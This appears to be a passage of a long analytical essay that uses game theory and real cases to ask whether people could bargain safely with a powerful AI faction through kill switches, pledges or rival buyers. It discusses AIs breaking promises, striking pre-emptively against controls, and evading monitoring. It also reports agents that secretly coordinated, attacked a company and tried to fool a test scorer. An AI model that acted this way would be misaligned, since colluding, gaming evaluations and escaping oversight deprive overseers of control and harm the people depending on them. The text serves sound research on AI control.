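A kill option also lets people hold up the AI. Suppose the faction spends 30 on data centres that depend on the plant. The owners know the faction would rather pay almost 10 a year than lose its electricity, so they could agree on protection costing 4 a year and later demand protection costing 9. On the agreed terms, the faction would gain 60 over time, or 30 after subtracting what it spent. If the owners used the option to take all 60, the faction would lose the 30 it spent. It would refuse the deal if it thought this more likely than not.

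The faction would also worry about mistakes and sabotage. The rival faction would benefit from disabling the plant and might bribe or threaten the owners into doing so. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that someone would disable the plant without cause, the bargain would be worth about 32 to the faction instead of 60, even before it paid for any data centres. The faction would then offer less protection, or build other plants so that it had less to lose. Those plants would weaken the owners' security even if the faction did not plan to default.

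The faction might also strike first. Mohseni points out that if an AI leaves people well off only because they could otherwise damage it, the AI would be better off without them. The danger grows if the owners' power to disable the asset weakens over time. Owners who expect protection to end in year nine have a reason to demand better terms, or even to disable the asset, while doing so is still likely to work. Fearon and Powell describe declining states in the same position. The faction can foresee that the owners might act and may try to remove their power first.

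Limiting the option would reduce these fears. If the owners could shut off only half of the plant, refusing their demands would cost the faction 5 a year, so the owners couldn't raise the price of protection above 5. But the faction would also have only 50 to lose instead of 100, so if the option weakened by 20 per cent a year, the faction would profit from defaulting as early as year two.

Both sides would also benefit from clear rules about when the owners may disable the plant. The faction has to believe that the owners will do so if it defaults and won't otherwise. Threatening to disable the plant whenever the faction seemed too strong would encourage it to hide its strength, which is why Mohseni advises against halting an AI for its capability alone.

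### Tractors taken from Ukraine

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that they moved some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that they couldn't start the harvesters, which had been locked remotely. CNN's source was a contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. According to Farm Equipment, a trade publication, the dealership disabled the machines. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer, said its stolen machines had also been locked.

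The lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters, at least at first, but it didn't prevent the theft or bring the machines back. The thieves may not have known about the lock, in which case it couldn't have deterred them. CNN's contact said that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts and seemed to have found consultants who were trying to bypass the lock. No major news organization appears to have reported whether the consultants succeeded.

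The dealership had no bargain with the troops, so the case is weak evidence about default. The complaints of John Deere's ordinary customers are closer to the faction's fear of hold-up. DW reports that some people worry the vehicles could be disabled for any reason, and that several lawsuits accuse the company of monopolizing repairs. Some American farmers have used pirated software to escape its restrictions. These buyers had paid for their machines and could go to court, yet some still looked for ways to depend less on the seller.

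### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* reported that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, its largest customer for these machines, had ways to disable them if China invaded Taiwan. The report relied on anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment.

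According to the full text carried by TechCentral, the machines also need such frequent upkeep that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML could therefore disable them more slowly by withholding service. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable".

Since China has not invaded, nobody outside the companies knows whether the shut-off would work in a war, or whether their governments would allow them to use it. There is also no way to tell whether it has helped deter an attack.

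In 2026, after the American commerce secretary raised concerns that one of ASML's machines had reached China, the company said it knew the location of all 340 it had made, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*. Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* describes a company document claiming that ASML could automatically detect any interruption, unusual behaviour or lost connection. Senior American officials remained sceptical. With this kind of monitoring, the plant's owners might learn that something had happened to their turbines, but not that the faction had stopped guarding their towns.

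Chinese chipmakers use many of ASML's older machines, and their case gives some evidence about how buyers respond to the threat of losing service. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would stop ASML from servicing many of these machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would then begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. But ASML's finance chief expected a full servicing ban to cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue, and the Dutch government opposed the bill. China has also introduced rules that allow it to penalize foreign companies for complying with American controls. Withholding service is therefore expensive for the seller, even in a dispute between companies and states that is unlikely to lead to war.

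Meanwhile, Chinese memory-chip makers have prepared by stockpiling enough of the older machines for three years of expansion. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that local suppliers' share of the Chinese market for chip-making tools rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. One industry veteran warns that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese competitor could hire ASML's local staff and learn from the abandoned machines. The threat of losing service doesn't fully explain these changes, because China was already seeking self-sufficiency and faced limits on what it could buy.

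The most advanced machines are harder to replace. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype of one in early 2025, and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Most industry experts thought a fully functional machine could take a decade. An AI faction with enough engineering skill might need much less time to replace whatever people could disable.

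## What could an AI faction put up as collateral?

A kill option puts at risk an asset the faction already holds. The faction could instead place something else it values outside its control and agree to forfeit it if it stopped protecting the owners. Economists often call such collateral a hostage, even when it is money.

After a complete sale, the faction saves 40 by defaulting, so the pledge must be worth more than 40 to it. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives this rule from a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who could gain by cheating. If the second player posts a pledge beforehand that is worth more to him than that gain, the first player can safely trust him. Both end up better off, so the second player posts the pledge voluntarily.

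### Pledges between firms

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary business. *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes threats, which firms use against rivals, from commitments, which they use to support exchange.

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) models a producer who must buy specialized equipment before the buyer knows whether he will want the goods. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and has no other use, the goods then cost 30 to make, and their value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the buyer pays only when he accepts delivery, Williamson's equations give a price of 50, the lowest at which the producer breaks even. The buyer then refuses delivery half the time, including when the goods are worth 45 to him and would cost only 30 to make.

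Now suppose the buyer posts a pledge worth 10, which the producer keeps if the buyer cancels. The price falls to 40, and the buyer accepts whenever the goods are worth more than 30, because he would lose the pledge by refusing. The producer breaks even with or without the pledge, but the pledge raises the buyer's average gain from 12.5 to 14.5.

The faction has a similar reason to offer a pledge, because it would gain 60 over time from a sale the owners would otherwise refuse.

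Williamson adds that a pledge can help screen out bad partners before a deal begins. A pledge would screen poorly in the sale of a power plant. A faction that intended to default would still give up a pledge worth 30 for a plant worth 100, since it would gain 70 by defaulting and only 60 by keeping its word.

### The ugly princess

Money would be the ideal pledge in this model, because it fully compensates the producer when the buyer cancels. But Williamson points out that in practice the producer may try to make the buyer cancel so that he can keep the money. For example, he might withhold information the buyer needs while technically complying with the contract.

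Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes the same difficulty with a sale of rice. A deposit discourages the buyer from backing out, but it also tempts the seller to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. The buyer could leave his eldest son with the seller instead. The son is precious to the buyer, but the seller would gain nothing by keeping him. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage. He should offer the ugly one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her.

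Suppose the faction pledges chips worth 50 to it and 50 to the owners. The owners could keep the chips by falsely accusing the faction of default, but they would lose their future protection. While they value that protection at 80, they have no reason to do this. After several quiet years, they might value it at only 30, and the false accusation would gain them 20. If the pledge were worth 50 to the faction but only 5 to the owners, they would lose 25 instead.

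The faction has as much reason to keep its promise in either case, since breaking it would save 40 but lose 50. But the faction has less to fear from the second pledge, so it is more likely to offer that pledge and less likely to attack the people holding it. The owners are also safer, because thieves have less reason to steal something that only the faction wants.

The faction could buy back an ugly pledge for less than it would pay for the chips. After a default, the owners would hold something worth 5 to them and 50 to the faction, so both sides would gain from a sale at any price in between. If they settled on 27.5, the faction would have saved 40 by defaulting and lost only 27.5, whereas the owners would not sell back the chips for less than 50. The owners might also be tempted to seize an ugly pledge when the faction had done nothing wrong, because they could demand a ransom for it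 even if they did not want to keep it.

One remedy is to take the decision away from the owners and have an automatic system destroy the pledge after a default, leaving nothing to ransom. Shastitko (2022), in *Credible commitments in contract relations*, models a pledge when both the giver and the holder may cheat, and explains why the party who receives a promise should not always get the pledge if the promise is broken. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could carry out commitments with complicated conditions like this one, but warns that such commitments could also rule out any recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion easier. The faction would have to accept the risk of losing the pledge to a false alarm. The system would also need protection because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, someone who can shut an agent down can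 stop it from keeping its commitments.

### Hostages in medieval Europe

Medieval rulers relied on hostages for many purposes, and the historian Bachrach notes that hostages appear in every kind of medieval source. Usually, one side gave the other a hostage to guarantee an agreement, which could be anything from a treaty to a debt. In principle, the hostage's life depended on whether the giver kept his word.

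Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, finds that people often broke agreements secured by hostages, but that their partners rarely executed the hostages. He regards hostages as a political institution, tied to kinship and alliances in the early Middle Ages, and thinks it is a mistake to see them as simple pledges.

Hostages may still have helped to secure agreements. Rulers presumably demanded them from the people they trusted least, and nobody knows how many more agreements would have collapsed without them. Captors did sometimes starve, mutilate or kill their hostages. But the rarity of executions is discouraging for the owners of the power plant. If a pledge is worth 50 to the faction and default saves it 40, the threat works only if the faction thinks it has at least an 80 per cent chance of losing the pledge. If the holder carried out such threats one time in ten, the pledge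 would deter no better than a certain loss of 5.

Friedman tells the story of John Marshal, who held Newbury Castle against King Stephen in England's twelfth-century civil war. John promised to surrender if no relief came within three days, and gave his young son William as a hostage. He used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had grown fond of William and spared him.

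The story comes from a biography of William written after his death, so John's defiance may be exaggerated. Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much the hostage mattered to John. He adds that John might have kept his word if he had believed Stephen would kill a hostage even with nothing left to gain from it.

### Chips and money

William was supposed to go home once his father had surrendered, but the plant's owners want protection indefinitely, so they could never return the faction's pledge. If the pledge were chips locked in a vault forever, the faction would already have lost them and would lose nothing more by defaulting. The pledge therefore has to keep benefiting the faction while somebody else controls it.

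The faction could put up computing hardware in a data centre that people guarded and could switch off. If this hardware brought it 5 a year indefinitely, cutting it off would cost the faction 50, enough to deter default. But chips wear out and become outdated. If the existing chips lost a quarter of their value each year, they would be worth only about 15 to the faction in total. To keep more than 40 at stake, it would have to keep replacing the guarded chips so that they brought it at least 13 a year, which is more than the 10 a year the power plant itself is worth.

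The faction might agree to this, since it could still use the chips. But it could limit its loss by buying other chips, and the guards would hold something the rival would pay well for. The machines would also be running the faction's own programs, which might find a way around the controls. Even if the controls held, a much stronger faction could storm the building.

Money keeps its value better than chips, and the faction could put it in escrow, where a third party would hold it until the terms were met. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes escrow for the reverse bargain, in which people pay a misaligned AI for its help. Most of the payment would stay invested until people could judge in hindsight whether the AI had cooperated. In a deal for protection, the faction would deposit its own money and collect the interest while it protected the owners.

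The collateral would need to be held by a third party that the faction couldn't overpower, and such a party would be hard to find. A bank balance is worth something only while banks and courts honour it, and a faction that could take what it wanted would care less about money. Land or a mine in territory that people controlled would be more useful to the faction, but it might be able to seize those too.

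A computer program could hold the faction's money as a deposit on a shared ledger that no single party controls. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) warns that users of such systems need assurance that commitments will keep their integrity in operation, and mentions a $20 million loss caused by exploiting an imbalance in the payoffs. Someone would also have to report whether the guards had turned up. The same paper notes that software agents can take on false identities more easily than people can, so a faction could attack the towns through an AI that claimed to have no connection with it, without losing its deposit.

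The pledge may also have to be much larger than the cost of protection. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers paying AI systems, which would forfeit all future payments if they rebelled. In its example, an AI cares only about its average outcome and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from rebelling. On a smaller scale, suppose default also gave the faction an even chance of seizing property worth 60 from the towns. Its expected gain from defaulting would rise from 40 to 70, so a pledge of 50 would no longer be enough.

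### The only copy

If no other copy existed, a model or dataset that only the faction could use would be almost a perfect "ugly princess", a hostage the owners wouldn't be tempted to keep. But John Marshal would have needed years to replace a son, while the faction could simply copy the file before handing it over. The owners could never be sure that it hadn't. A faction planning to default would have the strongest reason to keep a copy, so the pledge would be least reliable in the cases it was meant to guard against.

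The pledge would be more convincing if the faction had never held the file. For example, people might train a model on their own machines and let the faction send it questions. Even then, the faction would lose no more by defaulting than it would cost to train a replacement. If that cost was 50 on the day of the sale and halved every year, it would fall below 40 in about four months. The owners would also struggle to judge what the model was worth to the faction. Parisi (2017) notes that hostages are often hard to value because they may have no market price.

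A damaging secret might work better, because copying it would help the holder. Raub recounts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. Similarly, the faction could give the owners evidence that it had betrayed an ally. The owners could store copies in many places, so the faction couldn't take the secret back the way it could recapture a building. A secret about a flaw in the faction's defences would be less useful, since the faction could repair the flaw. Any secret would stop protecting the owners once the faction no longer needed or feared anyone who might learn it.

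### A rival's vault and a shared factory

The rival faction might be the only party strong enough to keep a pledge out of the buyer's reach, but it would profit from a default. It might stage attacks to make the buyer look negligent, or keep the pledge without any excuse. Something useless to people, such as one of the buyer's models, could also be very useful to the rival. The buyer would then forfeit the pledge and face a stronger rival. The bond would also fail if the buyer won the contest for power, because it could then take the pledge back.

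The last possible form of collateral doesn't need anyone to hold it. Williamson argues that a buyer can reassure a supplier by investing in equipment or staff that are valuable only while the supplies continue. Such a buyer will keep accepting deliveries in worse conditions than a buyer who hasn't invested. The faction could build a factory that only the town's engineers knew how to run. It wouldn't have to hand anything over, and people couldn't carry the factory off.

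The factory's value as collateral depends on how much less it would earn without the engineers, not on how much the faction spent on it. Suppose it earns the faction 6 a year with their help and 1 without it. By defaulting, the faction would lose 5 a year and save 4 in protection. If it learned to earn 3 a year without them, it would lose only 3 by defaulting, less than it would save. The investment could therefore lose its value as a pledge even though the factory was still running just as well. The engineers could also use their position to demand more than the agreed protection, as the holders of a kill option could.

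All of these pledges can lose value as the faction grows stronger, while the cost of protection can rise. If an attack raised one year's cost from 4 to 20, the remaining cost of protection would be 56, and a pledge of 50 would be too small. The owners would therefore need a larger margin than they would calculate from peacetime costs.

### Protection delivered first

The faction could avoid much of this by providing some protection before it received the plant. Lasting protection would cost it 40, and it could spend part of that on shelters, supplies and air defences, or on a refuge far from the fighting. The owners would hand over the plant only after inspecting the results.

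The faction would then have to trust the owners not to keep the plant, as in Thompson's game of payment in advance. The two sides could reduce this risk by exchanging in stages. The owners would hand over one generating unit as each part of the refuge was finished.

Advance delivery works best for things that people can check at once. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that people buying from an AI could verify some evidence of misalignment immediately, but could judge some kinds of useful work only later. In the sale of the plant, the owners could count sacks of grain and test a well. They would find it much harder to rule out a hidden flaw in the software of an air-defence system. The faction would also know the layout of any refuge it had built.

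The faction can't deliver some protective services in advance, such as warning of future attacks or responding to weapons that don't yet exist. But equipment could make the owners less dependent on these services. If the faction spent 25 on equipment at the start, and this cut the yearly cost of protection from 4 to 1.5, it would save only 15 by defaulting afterwards. A pledge worth 20 would then be enough, whereas the original promise needed one worth more than 40.

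The faction also can't deliver its own restraint in advance. However well it has behaved so far, it could still break a promise not to attack for as long as it is able to attack. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an AI's promise not to kill people as seemingly "impossible to verify". The taxonomy makes an exception if people can greatly improve their control over the AI, or if the deal itself reduces the AI's means of taking over.

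Defences can make restraint more profitable for the faction than attacking, but they can't guarantee it. If capturing the towns would bring the faction 20 and cost it 5, it would gain 15 by attacking. Defences that raised the cost to 25 would turn that gain into a loss of 5. But if the faction later became strong enough to halve the cost, it would again gain by attacking. The faction could also dismantle its weapons within range of the towns, in front of witnesses, before the owners handed over the plant, but it might then use the plant's electricity to build new ones.

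## Do rival buyers protect the sellers, or do rival sellers undercut one another?

The faction still has to fear its rival, even if it has little to fear from owners it no longer needs. If the owners could sell to the rival instead, or persuade it to punish a broken promise, they might get some of the security that courts would otherwise provide. But if the faction can choose among many sellers, the owners may undercut one another.

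### A market for theft

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* includes a game in which rivalry limits what AIs take from people. Several equally strong AIs each control an area. They can't steal from one another, and people can't punish them. The local AI can buy people's output, steal all of it, or skim, taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their productive capacity to a rival's area. They gain by moving because the rival takes less, perhaps having less use for what they make.

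The local AI skims under the same condition as the taxing AI in Thompson's other model:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, T is what it gets in a year of skimming, s is what it can still take each year after people have moved, and δ is its discount factor. Output falls here because people leave, whereas in the taxation model it fell because they lost their reason to produce. Rivalry makes the theft milder but doesn't make the AI pay for anything, because buying is still its worst option.

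How much milder it is depends on how much of their capacity people can move. Suppose the AI could take their whole output, worth 10 a year, its discount factor is 0.9 and they could move a fraction m of their capacity. After they left, it could still take 10(1 − m) a year. By Thompson's condition, it would leave them at most 0.9m of their output to keep them from going. That is 54 per cent of their output if they could move 60 per cent of their capacity, and 9 per cent if they could move 10 per cent.

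The owners of a power plant can move the crew but not the plant. If the faction could get 70 per cent of the plant's value without the crew, m is 0.3 and the faction would give up at most 2.7 a year, which is less than the 4 that protection costs. A plant near the boundary between two factions might be in a better position, because its owners could connect it to either side's grid and redirect nearly all of its output, unless the faction they were leaving seized the plant or cut the line first.

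Rivalry gives even less protection to owners who have already delivered. If the faction has the plant and can run it alone, it loses nothing when people leave, so s equals S. The left-hand side of the condition is then zero, and restraint isn't worthwhile for the faction however patient it is.

### Bidding with promises

Rivalry could help more before the sale, when both factions want the plant and the owners could auction it to whichever promised the most protection. But the winner might well be the faction least likely to keep its promise. A faction that means to default could promise anything, while one that means to keep its word would never promise protection costing more than the 10 a year the plant is worth to it. A higher bid also makes default more tempting, since breaking a promise that costs 9 a year saves the faction 90 instead of 40.

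If the owners keep the plant and sell electricity year by year, they can tell which bids to believe. A faction will keep a promise only if keeping it costs no more than δ(v − r). With v at 10 and δ at 0.9, that limit is 4.5 for a faction with a fallback of 5 and 7.2 for one with a fallback of 2. The owners should therefore sell to the faction that needs them more, even if the other promises more. But the needier faction may also be the one that is losing. If it had an even chance of being destroyed within the year, its effective discount factor would be 0.45, and the owners could count on only 3.6.

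A rival can also increase what a faction loses by defaulting, because the plant's electricity may then go to the rival. Economists call a deal's effect on someone outside it an externality. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives the example of a seller with one nuclear weapon and several competing nations as possible buyers, where each nation cares which of the others might get it. Suppose a faction has a fallback of 5.8, so its dependence is 4.2, just short of the 4.44 needed to make it keep a promise costing 4. If the rival would use the redirected electricity to do it an extra 0.5 a year of damage, the faction would lose 4.7 a year by defaulting, so it would keep its promise.

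If the faction mostly wanted to keep electricity from its rival, the same fear could lead it to destroy the plant instead of protecting the owners.

### A rival as guarantor

The owners might ask the rival to promise to attack the buyer if the buyer defaulted. The rival's role would resemble that of the outside states that sometimes guarantee a civil war settlement, except that the rival would also be one of the combatants.

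A guarantor deters default only if it would punish a buyer that broke its promise and leave alone a buyer that kept it. Suppose an attack would cost the rival 12. After a default, the owners would help it, perhaps by explaining how to disable the plant, and their help would be worth 3. The rival's decision then depends on how much it would gain from weakening the buyer:

| Rival's gain from weakening the buyer | If the buyer keeps its promise | If the buyer defaults |
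|---|---|---|
| 8 | No attack | No attack |
| 10 | No attack | Attack |
| 13 | Attack | Attack |

The guarantee works only when the gain is between 9 and 12. If the gain is smaller, the rival won't honour its guarantee. If it is larger, the rival will attack anyway, so the buyer gets nothing for protecting the owners. The owners could widen the range by promising the rival more help, such as the output of plants they hadn't yet sold.

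The punishment must also be severe enough to deter default. If a buyer would save 40 by defaulting and thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will attack in response, it must expect to lose more than 80 if attacked.

The rival has its own reason to want the promise kept, since the buyer can't use the resources that guard towns for the contest. But if the people in those towns run the buyer's power plant, the rival might prefer them unguarded. It would also have a strong reason to falsely claim that the buyer had defaulted, since that would bring it the owners' help.

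### When rivals stop competing

A contest for power probably won't last for ever. If it has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, the owners can expect about five years of rivalry. They may shorten that time themselves, because selling the plant to one faction makes that faction more likely to win. Owners who wanted the rivalry to last would have to support the weaker side, whose promises are worth less.

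The factions could also agree to stop bidding against each other. Suppose they have been offering protection costing up to 4.5 a year for each plant. If they divided the plants between them, each might get its share for protection costing 1, saving 3.5 a year on every plant. No court would enforce this agreement either, so it would last only if each faction preferred the savings to a surprise bid for the other's plants. Enemies may prefer the bid, since each plant one gained would also weaken the other.

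*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. This strongly suggests that the algorithms, though simple, had learned not to undercut each other. The same report cautions that most research on collusion between AI systems is speculative or limited to simple settings.

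Factions built from the same model might find it easier to cooperate, because each could reason that if it holds back, the other probably will too. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni similarly warns that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. Owners selling to two such factions might therefore have only one buyer in practice.

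An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence that AI agents can readily organize without permission. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with an outside researcher. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would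 produce information for the group.

These agents came from one developer and shared the aim of fooling the scorer, so they were not rival factions and one agent's success did not come at another's expense. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the activity. The incident is weak evidence about whether enemies would collude. It is more relevant to owners who assume that two AI systems are independent because their developer meant them to be, as OpenAI did with agents on its own computers.

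### The most that competition can add

Even if the factions never colluded and always paid what they bid, competition could raise the owners' price only so far. Mohseni considers several AIs bidding to work with people, who can choose only one of them. The winner is fully productive. The others produce a fraction θ as much, where θ is the AI's independence from people. If the winner gives people a share x of the resources, it keeps 1 − x of what it could produce, while a loser has θ. An AI will therefore raise its bid until

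x = 1 − θ

Competition between AIs can raise people's share of output to the full value their cooperation adds, but no higher, because at that point winning the bidding is no better than losing it. If the AIs could produce 60 per cent as much without people, bidding could raise people's share to 40 per cent. If they could produce 95 per cent as much, the limit would be 5 per cent, however many AIs were bidding.

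People won't get even that much if they also compete with one another. Mohseni supposes that several identical groups can each supply what an AI needs, and that it buys from whichever asks for least. For example, three towns might each own a suitable power plant when the faction needs only one. Before AI, each town's position was worth 50, and without a deal it would now be worth 20. If one town asks for enough protection to restore it to 50, another can ask for 45 and win the contract. The third can then ask for 40, and the bidding continues until the winner gets only 20, the same as it would have without a deal.

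This happens even if the faction can do nothing without a power plant, because the faction doesn't need any particular town's plant. If the towns' no-deal positions were worth 20, 25 and 30, the first town could win by asking for just under 25, but that is still only half of what it had before. Mohseni's exception is a coalition that controls the whole supply, which can hold out for more because the faction can't buy elsewhere.

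### Six plants out of ten

The towns in this example hurt one another only by asking for less. If the faction grows stronger with each purchase, a sale also directly harms the owners who have not sold. Segal studies one party making offers to many others when each deal affects everyone else. One of his examples is a corporate raider who would loot a company once he controlled it. Each shareholder who sells to him makes the looting more likely, which harms those who keep their shares.

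Suppose ten towns each own a power plant, and the faction needs six of them to supply itself. Life in each town is now worth 10, including 3 from its plant. Once the faction has six plants, it no longer needs the remaining owners and can take what it likes, so a town is left with 1 plus whatever the faction has paid it. Call that payment p, and suppose for now that the faction pays on delivery in food or equipment that the town can keep. Each owner's choice depends on what the others do:

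| Other owners who sell | If this owner refuses | If this owner sells | Payment needed to persuade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 10 | 7 + p | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 + p | 9 |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 1 + p | Almost nothing |

If the faction offers each town 1, the outcome depends on what the owners expect. If they all expect the others to refuse, they refuse too and each keep 10. If they all expect the others to sell, they rush to sell and each end up with 2, because an owner who is left out gets only 1.

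The faction might not have to wait for a panic. Suppose the six plants it needs are worth 60 to it, and it visits the owners one at a time, in public. If the first four refuse, it must buy all six remaining plants. Each of those owners could then stop it by refusing, and would ask for 9. The faction would pay the 54 and still come out ahead. The fourth owner can foresee that if it refuses, the faction will get its six plants anyway and the fourth town will be left with 1, so the owner sells for almost nothing. Every other owner can reason the same way as long as the faction has a spare plant to turn to. The first six owners therefore sell for almost nothing, because they know the faction could afford to pay 54 for the last six.

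The ten towns together lose 90, and the faction gains only 60. Segal explains that such sales still happen because the buyer has to offer each owner only slightly more than that owner would get by refusing. The buyer therefore profits by making refusal worse. Segal finds that too many people trade when a deal harms those who stay out of it.

Some rules would make this harder for the faction. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studies what happens when the buyer can't choose which set of expectations prevails or offer different terms to different people. If the faction had to offer all ten towns the same payment and couldn't count on a panic, it would need to offer each of them 9, for a total of 90, which is more than the plants are worth to it. If it could offer different terms, it could pay 9 to six of them and almost nothing to the other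 four, who would have no reason to hold out once they saw those offers. Economists call this divide and conquer. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, works out the best order for winning people over in a wide class of such problems.

Secret offers would stop the faction from using one sale to frighten the next seller, but they wouldn't necessarily protect the owners. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, show that divide and conquer can't succeed when offers are private and a surprising offer doesn't change what its recipient believes the others were offered. In the example of the ten towns, however, the faction could do well without divide and conquer by secretly offering each of six owners slightly more than 3. Each would think it was the only seller and accept, and the faction would get its six plants for little more than 18.

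The owners would be safer if the faction could pay only with a promise of later protection. An owner whose plant would complete the six knows the faction won't need anyone afterwards, and so won't believe a promise worth 9. The faction then can't threaten to buy the last plants it needs, so the earlier owners can refuse to sell without being left out. This distrust protects the owners, at least until the faction offers something on delivery or they panic.

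### Selling together

Five owners could stop the faction by jointly refusing to sell, because only five other plants would be left for it to buy. But the faction could buy those five cheaply and then pay one member of the group 9 to sell. A joint selling agreement therefore has to take the decision away from individual owners, for example by putting all ten plants into one company that can sell only if the members agree. The company would not sell for less than 90, so a faction that valued the plants at 60 would get none. If the plants were worth 120 to the faction, both sides could gain from a sale, and they would bargain over the difference of 30.

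If the owners kept their separate plants, each could leave a deposit with the group and forfeit it if they sold alone. With a deposit of slightly more than 10, even a panicking owner would demand more than 10 to sell, so six plants would cost the faction more than 60. But owners panic because they expect the faction to win, and its victory may make a deposit in a human bank worthless.

The agreement could instead end as soon as anyone sold, so each owner would know that its own sale would end the agreement for everyone. This would suit ten owners much better than a thousand. If each had a 1 per cent chance of selling by mistake or under duress, ten owners would have about a 90 per cent chance of staying together, and a thousand would have almost none. Segal proves a related result, that in large groups a small chance of people's replies going astray makes each person's choice nearly irrelevant.

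The members would also have to know about every sale, or the faction could buy their plants in secret. They would need courts that could still enforce agreements between people, and an exemption from laws against cartels. They would have to include foreign plants that could serve the faction equally well. Putting all the plants under one company would make secret sales harder, but it would also give the faction a single set of managers to bribe or threaten.

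A common price would not make the faction keep its word after the sale. The owners would do better to keep supplying electricity together and agree that all of them would stop if the faction abandoned any one town. Otherwise, a faction that needed only six of the ten plants could stop protecting four towns, one after another, without running short of electricity. Under the agreement, the other six owners would have to give up their own protection, at least for a while, to defend a town that was not theirs. They would be more likely to do this if they expected the faction to abandon their towns next.

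Even a strong agreement would leave out people who own nothing the faction wants. Mohseni gives a numerical example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what an AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about anyone, this group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI can produce 92 per cent as much without people as with them. But when the AI can produce just half as much without people, the rest of the population already needs it to give human welfare a weight of about 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, to stay as well off as before. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails. With the same advantages as the owners, they would not need the AI to care about them at that stage.

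The owners might insist on protection for everyone, but the faction could offer them a better deal that covered only their own families. If the faction was willing to spend 4 a year on guards, they could watch either a few hundred houses closely or a hundred thousand people thinly. People without plants would have more reason to trust a joint seller if they had a vote in it before bargaining began.

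## Would an AI faction keep a promise it no longer had to keep?

Pledges, kill options and rival buyers all substitute for trust. The owners would need none of them if it were in the faction's character to keep its word. The calculations so far have mostly left out this possibility.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would kill humanity. Its researchers argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that people should not count on an AI's character. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what people want and that people could still shut down. The AI asks people to let it become superintelligent and promises in return to spend much of the universe's resources on a future they would like. The owners of the power plant face a smaller version of this offer.

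### No honour and nothing to gain

People sometimes keep a promise to someone who can do nothing more for them. The institute gives the usual evolutionary explanation that a reputation for honesty was useful among people who dealt with one another repeatedly. Natural selection could not easily produce people who kept only the promises that affected their reputation, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. Developers make AI systems by adjusting a network's numerical settings a little at a time until its output improves. The institute doubts that this process would also produce a general dislike of cheating. An AI could get the benefits of a good reputation by working out which promises were worth keeping and keeping only those.

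Self-interest wouldn't make the faction keep its promise, because people can't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. As in the complete sale, the faction saves 40 by defaulting and loses nothing.

The institute's remaining argument applies even if some AIs would keep their promises. An AI that has bound itself and one that is lying, or mistaken about itself, would tell people the same thing. The institute compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should then pay only if he is at least 80 per cent sure the car works.

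Suppose the power plant is worth 60 to its owners and lasting protection is worth 80. They should then sell only if they are at least 75 per cent sure that the faction will keep its word. Suppose also that three in ten such factions would do so, and that the owners judge a faction correctly 80 per cent of the time. Only about 63 per cent of the factions they judged trustworthy would keep their word, so the owners shouldn't sell even to a faction they trust. If they judged correctly 90 per cent of the time, the figure would be about 79 per cent, and they could sell.

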